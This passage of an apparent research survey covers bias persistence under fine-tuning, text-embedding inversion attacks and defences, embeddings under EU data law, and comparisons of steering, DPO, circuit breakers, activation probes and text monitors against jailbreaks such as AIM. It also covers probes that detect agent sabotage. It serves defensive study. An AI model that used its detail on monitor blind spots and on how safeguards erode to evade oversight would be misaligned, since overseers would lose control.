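Jin and colleagues found that freezing a repaired encoder did not consistently make the repair last longer. Freezing reduced bias further when they moved from Stormfront to Gab, but increased it in their two other tests and made the classifiers less accurate. They suggest that a head with a less flexible encoder relies on simple, misleading cues. Freezing also preserves any bias the repair missed.

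*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a planted bias. The researchers added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures used to train an image model, then adapted the model to other tasks. The square still caused errors, though fewer when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they trained only a new head. They then spread squares evenly across all classes in the new data, so that a square did not predict the class. Fine-tuning the whole network now removed the bias, but training only the head did not remove it fully.

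Changing all the weights is not enough if the new data have no bearing on the bias. Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, whose update from an example x with label y is proportional to

(σ(w·x) − y)x,

where σ turns the score into a probability. Suppose the weights are (1, 2), the second input registers a yellow square, and no picture in the new data has one. Every x then has a zero in second place, so every update does too. The classifier can train for as long as it likes and the weight of 2 will remain.

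The amount of fine-tuning data also matters. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) trained an image model to predict gender, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise 11 other attributes from 1,024 celebrity photographs. The fine-tuned model was more biased than those built on less gendered starting models for four of the attributes, but not for the other seven. The starting model stopped mattering after about 512 pictures for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see and more closely correlated with gender.

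They could also correct the bias by changing which pictures they trained on. When women made up 20% of the training pictures with eye bags, the false-positive rates for men and women differed by 0.46. Raising the share to 30% reduced the difference to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and 40% reduced it to 0.05 with a small loss. Balancing the training data worked much less well for Steed and colleagues, who point out that it leaves the wording around each pronoun or group name unchanged.

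Even a great deal of later training often barely changes a particular bias in a language model. In both Mistral and Falcon, Sivakumar and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between occupational biases before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, found something similar in BART after fine-tuning it to summarise news. They replaced the names in biographies but kept the stated nationality. With Asian names, 27% of summaries gave the nationality that the name suggested, compared with 3% for names from the Americas. Training only small added modules halved the overall error rate, but the errors still mostly involved the same nationalities.

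*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) followed the open model Olmo-3-7B through each stage of its training. The study measured a harmless kind of bias, repeating one answer where many would do, such as always naming the monarch when asked for a random butterfly. Biases that persisted when the question was reworded appeared on 9.8% of prompts in the base model and on 12.6% at the end of training. Biases tied to one wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Later training mostly added new biases, and the total number of persistent ones changed little.

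Fine-tuning can still be the fairer choice when the fine-tuning data directly concern the decision being made. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that, in predictions from tables of personal data, fine-tuned language models were significantly fairer than prompted ones in 72.2% of comparisons. Correcting the training data improved them further.

### From bias to dangerous knowledge

A company that builds a customer-service assistant will fine-tune it on conversations about orders and refunds. These have nothing to do with pathogens, just as Salman and colleagues' new pictures had nothing to do with yellow squares. So the finding that fine-tuning data can outweigh the base model is no reason to think this training will remove dangerous knowledge.

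The failure of repairs to the base model doesn't fully apply to dangerous knowledge either. An unbiased base model can learn a stereotype from a lender's past decisions, as the model with random weights did from biographies. Harmless data can't teach a model to make a weapon in the same way, although Łucki and colleagues found that it can restore knowledge that unlearning only suppressed. If a developer could remove that knowledge entirely, the protection would last until someone supplied hazardous material. A successful repair to the base model is therefore more valuable for dangerous knowledge than for bias.

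Removing bias and blocking dangerous answers also have different aims. Arzaghi and colleagues wanted two answers to be equally likely, and ordinary unlearning didn't achieve this because it pushed Gemma's probability for the anti-stereotypical answer to almost 100%. With instructions for making a weapon, the goal is to push the probability as close to zero as possible. Partial reductions also differ in value. A lender that reduces an unfair gap by a tenth helps some of its applicants, but cutting dangerous answers by a tenth gives little protection against someone who can keep asking.

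Finally, the best fairness results came from people who chose their fine-tuning data carefully to make their systems fair. An attacker with open weights also chooses the fine-tuning data, but does so to make the system unfair.

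## Should embeddings be protected like the text they encode?

Someone who steals a database of embeddings doesn't need to make a model answer, as an attacker with open weights does, because the vectors already hold the information. Refusal training and filters act on the text a model produces, so they offer no protection here. The owner's only options are to change the vectors before sharing them, as when information about chest tubes was erased from X-ray embeddings, or to restrict who gets them.

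Many companies treat embeddings as safer than text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted search services that receive only embeddings. The service finds the stored vector closest to a query and returns its index number, which the customer uses to look up the document on their own computer. Reconstructing a text from its vector is called *embedding inversion*, and this setup protects the documents only if the service can't do it.

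### Guess, re-embed, compare, correct

The obvious way to invert an embedding is to embed one text after another until the vectors match. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens, so nobody can try them all. The method of Morris and colleagues, vec2text, searches more cleverly for the text

x̂ = argmax_x cos(φ(x), e),

where e is the stolen vector, φ is the encoder, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

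To recover a text from its embedding e, an attacker first generates a guess with a language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder that produced e. A second model takes the guess, its embedding, e and the difference between the two embeddings, and produces a corrected text. The attacker repeats the cycle with each new text. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights, only the ability to submit text and receive its embedding, a service that companies such as OpenAI sell to the public.

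In one example, vec2text's first round got the painter Nabo Gass's name and country right but the birthday and birthplace wrong. By the fourth round, the sentence matched the original exactly, including the commas. The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text recovered exactly, and the overlap in words at the best setting.

| Encoder and text | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, tracking several candidates | Word overlap |
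|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0.0 | 40.6 | 92.0 | 99 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0.0 | 14.8 | 60.9 | 96 |
| OpenAI's ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 84 |

Most of the method's success comes from re-embedding each guess. In a separate comparison, 50 rounds of correction recovered 52.0% of texts exactly, but only 4.2% when the correcting model wasn't given the embedding of its own guess. The method is therefore much less effective for an attacker who can't query the encoder.

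An attacker may not need the exact text, since a patient's name and the gist of a hospital note already reveal a good deal. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of hospital notes. The notes were cut to 32 tokens and contained invented names that earlier researchers had inserted. Although the inversion model was trained on Wikipedia, it recovered 89% of the full names. It reproduced only 26% of the notes word for word and did worst on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic".

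### How far the result extends

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment with the published inversion models and recovered 94% of the 32-token texts exactly. The models worked best on texts of the length they were trained on. The published model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts, while Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% for a model trained at the shorter length. On several datasets from other fields, the new scores were well below the original ones, perhaps because the original work used different versions of the models and samples as small as 90 texts.

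Passwords are a harder test because they often have little meaning for an encoder to capture. Seputis and Langerak embedded passwords from a 2015 leak. The inversion model for ada-002 recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, while the model for GTR-base recovered none.

Elaasar and Lopes tested two newer commercial encoders alongside GTR-base. They trained vec2text on web passages and applied it to 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and stray spaces.

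| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

These rates depend heavily on the attacker's effort. GTR-base looks fairly safe in these results, although a 2023 attack recovered 92% of the texts from its embeddings. The attack used here made at most five corrections and followed one candidate at a time, so 47.4% is not an upper limit. Training it on the OpenAI encoder took about 61 hours on five graphics processors, which a small company could manage.

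The high rate for health-related instructions doesn't mean that medical text is especially exposed. The instructions were questions to a chatbot, not patient records, and many probably began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess without any embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often a model would do so. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between the encoders may be due to chance.

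Two gaps in the evidence matter more to someone deciding how to store embeddings. The first is text length. Morris and colleagues tested texts of up to 128 tokens, while popular encoders accept thousands. Longer texts are clearly harder to recover, but the size of an embedding doesn't by itself rule out recovery. A vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576 bits, and 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 need at most about 15,000. Many systems also split long documents into passages and embed each one separately, which brings the text closer to the lengths researchers have tested.

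The other gap is in the evidence about recovering particular facts, such as a diagnosis, a dose or an account number. Elaasar and Lopes found that reconstructed prose was very similar to the original by an automatic measure, but a sentence can score well on such a measure with the wrong number in it. The hospital notes provide good evidence about names. For most other sensitive details, nobody knows how often an attacker would recover the right one, or could tell that it was right.

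### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

Vec2text requires the encoder that produced the embeddings, which a stolen database may not identify. But keeping the encoder's name secret gives weak protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows that an outsider can often identify the encoder behind a search system from a list of candidates. Different encoders return different documents for some queries, so the outsider runs the same queries with each candidate and rules out any whose results differ from the system's. The outsider can do this without seeing any vectors or rankings, but needs access to the same documents and a list that includes the right encoder.

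Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tackle the case where the attacker has only vectors from an unknown encoder. Their method, vec2vec, translates these vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker does have. Ordinary translation methods learn from pairs, meaning the same text embedded by both encoders. vec2vec uses two unrelated collections of vectors and looks for a translation that satisfies several conditions:

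- A second network can't tell translated vectors from real ones in the target space.
- Translating a vector there and back returns it to where it started.
- Vectors that were close together before translation remain close together afterwards.

The first condition alone would allow a translation that put the vector for a cake recipe where the vector for a tax form belongs, as long as the overall distribution looked right. The other conditions rule out most such errors. When Jha and colleagues removed the condition on distances, the method did no better than random matching.

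In tests on questions and answers based on Wikipedia, vec2vec translated embeddings between pairs of text encoders. When the encoders were built on different underlying models, the correct vector was the nearest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases. Without translation, the rate was practically zero.

Medical records were much harder, with rates from 1% to 60% across the same pairs of encoders. Jha and colleagues then compared each translated record with 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any of the ten closest applied to the patient. This succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for someone with the right encoder. However, the translator had trained on a million Wikipedia-based vectors from the "unknown" encoder. A thief with only a hospital's database would have to train on the hospital's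 vectors and match them to text from elsewhere, which may be harder.

So far, text recovered from translated embeddings is only approximate. It can reveal the topic, and sometimes a name, but not the message. On 50 emails from the energy company Enron, a language model judged that the reconstructions revealed some information about up to 80% of the emails for the best pairs of encoders. For example, a note that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a remark about an upcoming expense statement.

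The method also needs a lot of data. It found the right match 81% of the time with 50,000 vectors from the unknown encoder, but only 1% with 10,000. Training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. An unknown encoder therefore gives a small database some protection for now, but relying on it for a large one would be unwise.

### Do different models learn the same representation?

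vec2vec can work only if different encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and that the similarity grows as models improve. Under their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, networks trained on different data, even on pictures and on text, converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same kind of data and training objective, in which someone can learn to translate between the representations without any pairs.

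In 2026, several groups disputed how much of the measured similarity is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Vectors with more coordinates have more ways to agree by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper models have more layers to compare, so a high score is more likely.

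Their correction shuffles one model's vectors so that each picture gets a random caption, then recomputes the score many times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, the corrected score is

max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of points, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score that counts shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

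Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how many examples are searched. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* used 1,024 pictures with captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) searched up to 15 million and found cases where the larger set gave the vision model and the language model each a better match, but no longer the same one.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both criticisms. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test depends on finer distinctions. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection's size, the agreement stayed nearly constant. They also argue that the correction for the best pair of layers can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected CKA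 trend kept its direction, so they consider convergence of the whole arrangement an open question.

The dispute has limited bearing on privacy because it mostly concerns pictures and text, whereas a thief usually wants to translate between two text encoders, and vec2vec provides direct evidence that this is possible. The two encoders also don't need to place texts at the same distances from each other, because the translator can stretch and bend the space. But the similarity between encoders has limits that matter to an attacker. When Jha and colleagues translated into the space of CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, the rate of correct matches was at most 35%, and for one encoder it was zero.

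### Adding noise to the vectors

The simplest way to change an embedding before storing it is to add a small random number to each coordinate. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and vec2text's reconstructions of the text. They scored search with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten best documents come first in the right order. They scored reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a reconstruction shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

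| Noise per coordinate | Search quality | BLEU after inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A noise level of 0.01 looks like a very good tradeoff, since search loses only 2% of its quality while the attack loses almost all its effectiveness. For a vector of length 1 with 768 coordinates, the total noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28. That moves the vector a little, but usually not past its neighbours. At 0.1, the noise is nearly three times as long as the vector, and search fails completely.

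However, the attacker in this test had trained on clean vectors and made no attempt to deal with the noise. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built an attack that does. They first explain why vec2text fails. If the attacker can only query a noisy version of the encoder, the difference between the target and a guess x̂ is

(z − φ(x̂)) + (ε₁ − ε₂),

where z is the clean target and ε₁ and ε₂ are the two doses of noise. As the guess improves, the first part shrinks but the second stays at a length of about 0.39. The correcting model ends up chasing noise.

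Their attack first trains a network to remove noise from the vectors. This normally requires clean examples, which the attacker doesn't have. But a result by the statistician Charles Stein lets the attacker estimate a denoiser's average error from noisy vectors alone, if the noise is normally distributed and its size is known. Ten queries with the same text are enough to estimate the size to within about 1%. The table gives BLEU scores at a noise level of 0.01.

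| Attack | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| With denoising | 48.8 | 31.5 |
| No noise, for comparison | 62.5 | 43.9 |

Denoising recovered 78% of the BLEU score that the attack reaches on clean GTR-base vectors. It also worked on medical exam questions, which were not in its training data, with a score of 48.7 compared with 66.9 without noise. Doubling the noise to 0.02 reduced the score on ordinary text only to 39.7. A noise level between 0.02 and 0.1 may stop this attack and leave search usable, but neither study tested search in that range.

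Owners can also weaken this protection by adding fresh noise each time a vector leaves the database. Someone who collects 25 noisy copies of the same vector can average them and reduce the noise to a fifth. If owners use noise at all, they should add it once and store only the result.

Rounding has a similar effect to noise and is easier to apply. Seputis and Langerak stored each coordinate in 8 bits. On a collection of arguments, the BLEU score of the text recovered by inversion fell from 59.1 to 19.0, and search quality didn't change. On short questions from Quora, the BLEU score fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. This attacker had not adapted to the defence either. Any attacker can round their own training vectors in the same way, which would probably reduce the protection.

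*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to choose the noise added to each embedding. Training rewards the network for keeping the vector near its original position, hiding signs of personal information from a classifier, and moving the vector towards the centre of a group of similar ones. The final shift always has the same length. Across four datasets, vec2text scored below 3 BLEU on the protected vectors, and classifiers that used them were right 74.5% to 79% of the time, compared with 63% to 73% with ordinary noise and 86% to 98.5% with no protection.

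Learned noise is therefore better than random noise at this level of protection, but it still lowers accuracy by 11 to 23 percentage points. Tang and colleagues measured accuracy on classification, not on search, which is more sensitive to noise. Their shift had a length of 2.5, close to that of the random noise that ruined search for Morris and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also assume the attacker can't obtain the network that chooses the noise. Given Wang and colleagues' result, a defence tested only against standard vec2text also needs testing against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

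### Keeping the vectors out of reach

Some defences use a secret to disguise the vectors. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes one that multiplies every vector by a number only the user knows. This leaves the angles between vectors unchanged, so search still works. But many encoders produce vectors of length 1, so an attacker can recover the originals by dividing each scaled vector by its length.

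A secret rotation of the whole embedding space would be harder to undo and would still allow search. But to an attacker, a rotated encoder is another unknown encoder, which is the problem vec2vec addresses. Any transformation that keeps the distances needed for search also keeps the structure vec2vec uses, so this kind of secret seems likely to protect small databases better than large ones.

Proper encryption doesn't have this weakness, because encrypted vectors reveal no distances to someone without the key. It works well for protecting vectors on a stolen disk or backup. But an ordinary search server has to decrypt the vectors to compare them, so encryption on disk doesn't protect them from the company that runs the server or an intruder who controls it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, avoids this problem but requires much more computation. An owner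 can also run the search on its own machines and not send the vectors to anyone.

Access control is the least technical of these measures, and the case for it is the clearest. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access rules and retention periods suited to the text the embeddings came from. These don't reduce search quality or depend on guessing what the next attack can do. For short passages, owners should treat a vector as a copy of the text. The same rule is the sensible default for long documents. The evidence there is weaker, but attacks have improved since 2023, and someone who steals a vector now can use later attacks on it.

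Restricting access to the encoder is less promising. It would deprive vec2text of the feedback it depends on, but anyone can pay to use the most widely used encoders or download them for free. An organisation that trains its own encoder and keeps it private gets more protection, as long as nobody leaks texts along with their embeddings.

### Are embeddings personal data?

Morris and colleagues argue that embeddings should be protected like raw text, both technically and "perhaps legally". In the European Union, legal protection depends on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under its recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means people are reasonably likely to use to identify them. The definition does not require the information to be readable. Face templates, which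 are embeddings of faces, count as biometric data when a system uses them to recognise individuals.

The case is fairly simple for the organisation that owns the documents, because its database links each vector to a document. The vector for a patient's note therefore relates to a person the organisation can identify, whether or not anyone can reconstruct the note from the vector.

It is less clear whether vectors count as personal data for an outside search service that holds nothing else. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all circumstances. It matters whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. A service that knows the encoder and holds vectors of short texts containing names would find it hard to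 argue that it can't identify them, given how many names vec2text recovered from hospital notes. A service that holds vectors of long technical manuals has a much better argument.

Regulators have said more about models than about stored embeddings. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because training breaks texts into fragments and blends them into abstract relationships. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December. Its Opinion 28/2024 advised authorities to judge case by case, and to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant.

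Hamburg's reasoning applies poorly to a stored embedding, which represents one text rather than a blend of millions. The Board's test is easier to apply, and embeddings of short personal texts would probably fail it, based on the evidence from vec2text. Adding noise wouldn't necessarily change that, since an assessment of the likely means of recovering the text would have to include denoising.

Elaasar and Lopes point out that an organisation that keeps only embeddings to reduce the data it holds may still hold recoverable text. If a patient asks a hospital to erase a note, the hospital should also delete the note's embedding and any copies held by a search service.

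## Does reading or steering representations work better than training and filtering outputs?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can read and modify the model's internal vectors in every conversation without changing the weights. *Representation engineering*, a term Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, covers methods that read these vectors to detect something or modify them to change the model's behaviour. The established alternatives, preference training and filters, work on text.

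In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, editing the vectors worked better than anti-bias prompts, but prompts are a weak baseline. Guan and colleagues ran a more demanding test, comparing steering with preference training on the same data, and probes with text filters on the same conversations. Preference training on outputs controlled the models much better than steering did. Probes performed almost as well as the text filters and needed only a tiny fraction of the extra computation.

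### Steering and probing along one direction

To build a *steering vector*, a developer collects safe and unsafe answers, runs them through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. If μ_safe and μ_unsafe are the averages of the two sets, the vector is

v = (μ_safe − μ_unsafe) / ‖μ_safe − μ_unsafe‖.

While the model runs, the operator replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

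where α is the strength. Suppose safe answers average (1, 3) and unsafe ones average (4, −1). The difference is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 2, a hidden state at (4, −1) moves to (2.8, 0.6), two fifths of the way to the safe average.

A probe used as a monitor computes a score and leaves the hidden state alone:

s = θ·h + b.

The operator raises an alarm when s passes a threshold. With θ = (0.6, −0.8), the reverse of v, and b = −0.7, the unsafe average scores 2.5 and the safe average scores −2.5. Developers usually fit θ and b to labelled examples. A conversation has many tokens, so they also need a rule for combining their scores.

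A direction that works for reading may be useless for steering. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations (invented facts), but steering did not correct them in any of the seven models tested. A probe can use any direction that correlates with the error, but steering works only if later layers use that direction to produce the error.

### Training on answers, and two methods in between

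DPO, short for direct preference optimization, is the form of preference training in this comparison. Each training example is a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues, who published the method in 2023, minimise

L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)).

Δ⁺ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 4 and lowers the rejected one's by 6, the loss falls to 0.31. The formula contains no hidden states, so training can adjust any weights that lower the loss.

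The output-level alternative to a probe is a *text monitor*, a separate model that reads the conversation and estimates whether it is harmful. The monitor is usually a language model too, often smaller than the one it checks.

*Circuit breakers*, which Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed in 2024, fall between steering and preference training. They change the weights, as DPO does, but the training signal comes from hidden states. On harmful text, the method minimises

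max(0, cos(h, h₀)),

where h₀ is the original model's hidden state and h is the new one. A second term keeps hidden states on harmless text close to the originals. If h₀ is (1, 0), a new state of (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.6, and (0, 1) has none. Training therefore turns the hidden states on harmful text until they are at least at right angles to their old direction, and the later layers can no longer use them to continue a harmful answer. RMU, by contrast, pushes them towards a fixed random point.

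Circuit breakers need no extra machinery while the model runs, but they did worse than DPO in detoxification tests by Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) strengthen the parts of a model that already produce refusals. They compare pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a request to make a "bomb" or a "model", and find the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that respond to the harmful word. They then find the heads and neurons whose output points along the average difference between refusals and ordinary answers, and multiply the output weights of both sets of components by a constant. Across six models, this raised the share of safe responses under attack from 43.2% to 69.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 1.7%. The method needs no training, but about three in ten responses under attack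 were still unsafe.

### Steering against preference training

Guan and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Every method used the same 5,406 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. DPO treated the answers as preferred and rejected examples, and the steering methods used them to find differences between hidden states.

Two of the three steering methods add a fixed vector. One uses the difference of averages described above, and the other uses the direction of a linear probe. The third, *flow steering*, trains a small network to move the hidden states of unsafe answers towards those of safe ones. The network computes a separate shift for each hidden state and applies it in three steps.

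The researchers then sent the models harmful requests using two known jailbreaks, AIM and refusal suppression. A language model classified each answer by whether it gave usable help, and its labels matched a human reviewer's on 98.6% of 624 sample answers. The researchers repeated the tests after fine-tuning the models on 20,000 harmless instructions, without renewing any of the safeguards. The table gives averages over the three models before and after this fine-tuning.

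| Method | AIM success rate | Refusal-suppression success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.288 → 0.394 | 0.205 → 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.017 → 0.149 | 0.277 → 0.175 |
| Flow steering | 0.308 → 0.602 | 0.198 → 0.358 | 0.281 → 0.308 |
| Steering by difference of averages | 0.407 → 0.739 | 0.291 → 0.398 | 0.217 → 0.164 |
| Steering by probe direction | 0.409 → 0.735 | 0.289 → 0.391 | 0.203 → 0.164 |

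Of the attacks that had worked before fine-tuning, DPO blocked nearly all and flow steering blocked about a quarter to a third, while the two simpler methods had almost no effect. The simpler methods may have failed because the researchers gave their fixed vectors a length and strength of one, which is a small push because hidden states are usually much longer. However, pushing harder was unreliable. In a wider search, the researchers also tried the difference-of-averages vector, which was meant to make the models safer, at a strength of four. Adding it at one layer lowered attack success from 0.606 to 0.514 on the smallest model but raised it from 0.388 to 0.618 on Llama.

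Steering worked better than DPO when data were scarce. With 200 carefully filtered pairs, flow steering reduced the smallest model's refusal-suppression rate to 0.274, compared with 0.335 for DPO. With 1,000 pairs, DPO was ahead (0.240 against 0.263), and with all 5,406 it reached 0.003, while flow steering barely improved. Steering could therefore help with a newly discovered kind of harm for which few examples exist. But a model that still helps with more than a quarter of harmful requests is not well protected, so a developer would do better to collect more examples soon.

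DPO also generalized further beyond its training data. When Guan and colleagues used DPO to train Llama only on answers about toxicity, attack success on general harmful requests fell from 0.373 to 0.093. Flow steering built from the same answers reduced it only to 0.329. A control that targets outputs can therefore have a broader effect than one that targets representations, perhaps because DPO can adjust weights in every layer while steering shifts the vectors at one layer.

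Most of the side effects appeared in the smallest model. DPO raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 47.6% to 69.2%, and flow steering raised them to 63.2%. Flow steering also cut this model's accuracy on the general exam MMLU from 57.6% to 43.2%. Neither larger model lost accuracy on the exam under flow steering.

### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

Guan and colleagues emphasise that attack success rose most in the DPO models after harmless fine-tuning. But it also rose in the unprotected models, so the increase overstates how much of DPO's effect disappeared. After the fine-tuning, DPO still lowered the AIM success rate much more than flow steering did. Compared with unprotected models that had the same fine-tuning, DPO lowered it by 0.299 and flow steering by 0.133. Before the fine-tuning, the reductions were 0.384 and 0.103.

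Results also varied widely around the average. After fine-tuning, AIM worked 2.9% of the time on the DPO version of Llama but 86.9% of the time on the DPO version of Qwen2.5-14B, close to the 96.2% for the unprotected version. A developer can't assume that preference training will hold up in one model because it did in another.

How well steering survived fine-tuning depended heavily on the layer. With flow steering on Llama, the AIM attack success rate before fine-tuning was 0.077 at layer 8 and 0.153 at layer 16. After fine-tuning, it was 0.712 at layer 8 and 0.099 at layer 16, so choosing the layer by testing only the original model would have meant picking the less durable one.

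The safeguards were not updated in these tests. A company that fine-tunes its own model can avoid much of this damage by checking for it and then repeating DPO or recomputing the steering vector.

### Probes against text monitors

To compare monitoring methods, Guan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B, using 20,000 labelled answers. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter text monitor on the same examples and also tested Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor with four billion parameters. Every monitor judged answers that Qwen2.5-32B had written under the two jailbreaks.

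The table first gives each monitor's AUROC for ranking harmful answers above safe ones. The next two columns come from a separate test in which the monitors ran while the model wrote each answer. The rolling probe averages its scores over every stretch of 16 tokens and uses the highest average.

| Monitor | AUROC on finished answers | Harmful answers caught during writing | Safe answers flagged during writing | Extra operations per conversation |
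|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% | 2.3 million |
| Probe, rolling | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 4.5 million |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 0.995 | 57.5% | 16.3% | 7.0 trillion |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% | 3.4 trillion |

Qwen3Guard was the most accurate monitor overall and usually raised its first alarm earliest, about 3% of the way through a harmful answer, compared with 14% for the rolling probe. The rolling probe raised fewer false alarms than any other monitor. The results for the fine-tuned text monitor show that a monitor can judge finished answers well but still judge partial ones poorly.

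Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the hidden states anyway. Qwen3Guard needs about 750,000 times as much extra computation as the rolling probe, but replacing it with the probe would cut total computation by only about a ninth. This is because Qwen3Guard has four billion parameters and the main model has 32 billion, so Qwen3Guard takes roughly an eighth as much computation per token. The saving is larger when the monitor is closer in size to the main model. Anthropic found that filtering its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

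AUROC also doesn't account for the operator's choice of threshold. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers, the averaging probe flagged 19.0% of them and Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%. The researchers had only 51 safe answers for choosing the thresholds, so some error was likely. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns more generally against treating a good ranking as a valid alarm. It cites evidence that interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can make an AI agent less successful.

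Text monitors have an advantage with harmful answers because the harm is in the text. Sabotage by an AI agent can be harder to see, since each action may look ordinary. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that probes detected sabotage better than every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, and cost much less to run, though it warns that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. For hallucinations, *Detection Without Correction* found that in models above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was about as good a warning sign as a probe, or better. A probe is therefore most likely to be worth using when the evidence is missing from the visible text, or when an operator needs a warning before the model has written anything.

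### Acting on an alarm

Guan and colleagues also used the rolling probe to restore the safety of the DPO version of Qwen2.5-14B after harmless fine-tuning, which had raised the average success rate of the two jailbreaks from 0.058 to 0.500. Replacing every flagged answer with a refusal reduced the rate to 0.042, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers worked equally well in this model but less reliably in others. Steering more strongly when the probe raised an alarm had erratic results and sometimes made attacks more successful.

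This is good evidence for adding a monitor, but not for choosing a probe over another kind of monitor. The researchers ran the 14-billion-parameter model's finished answers through the 32-billion-parameter model and probed the larger model's hidden states, not the smaller one's. This takes more computation than running Qwen3Guard. The larger model also hadn't been fine-tuned, so the probe wasn't tested against the update that had weakened DPO.

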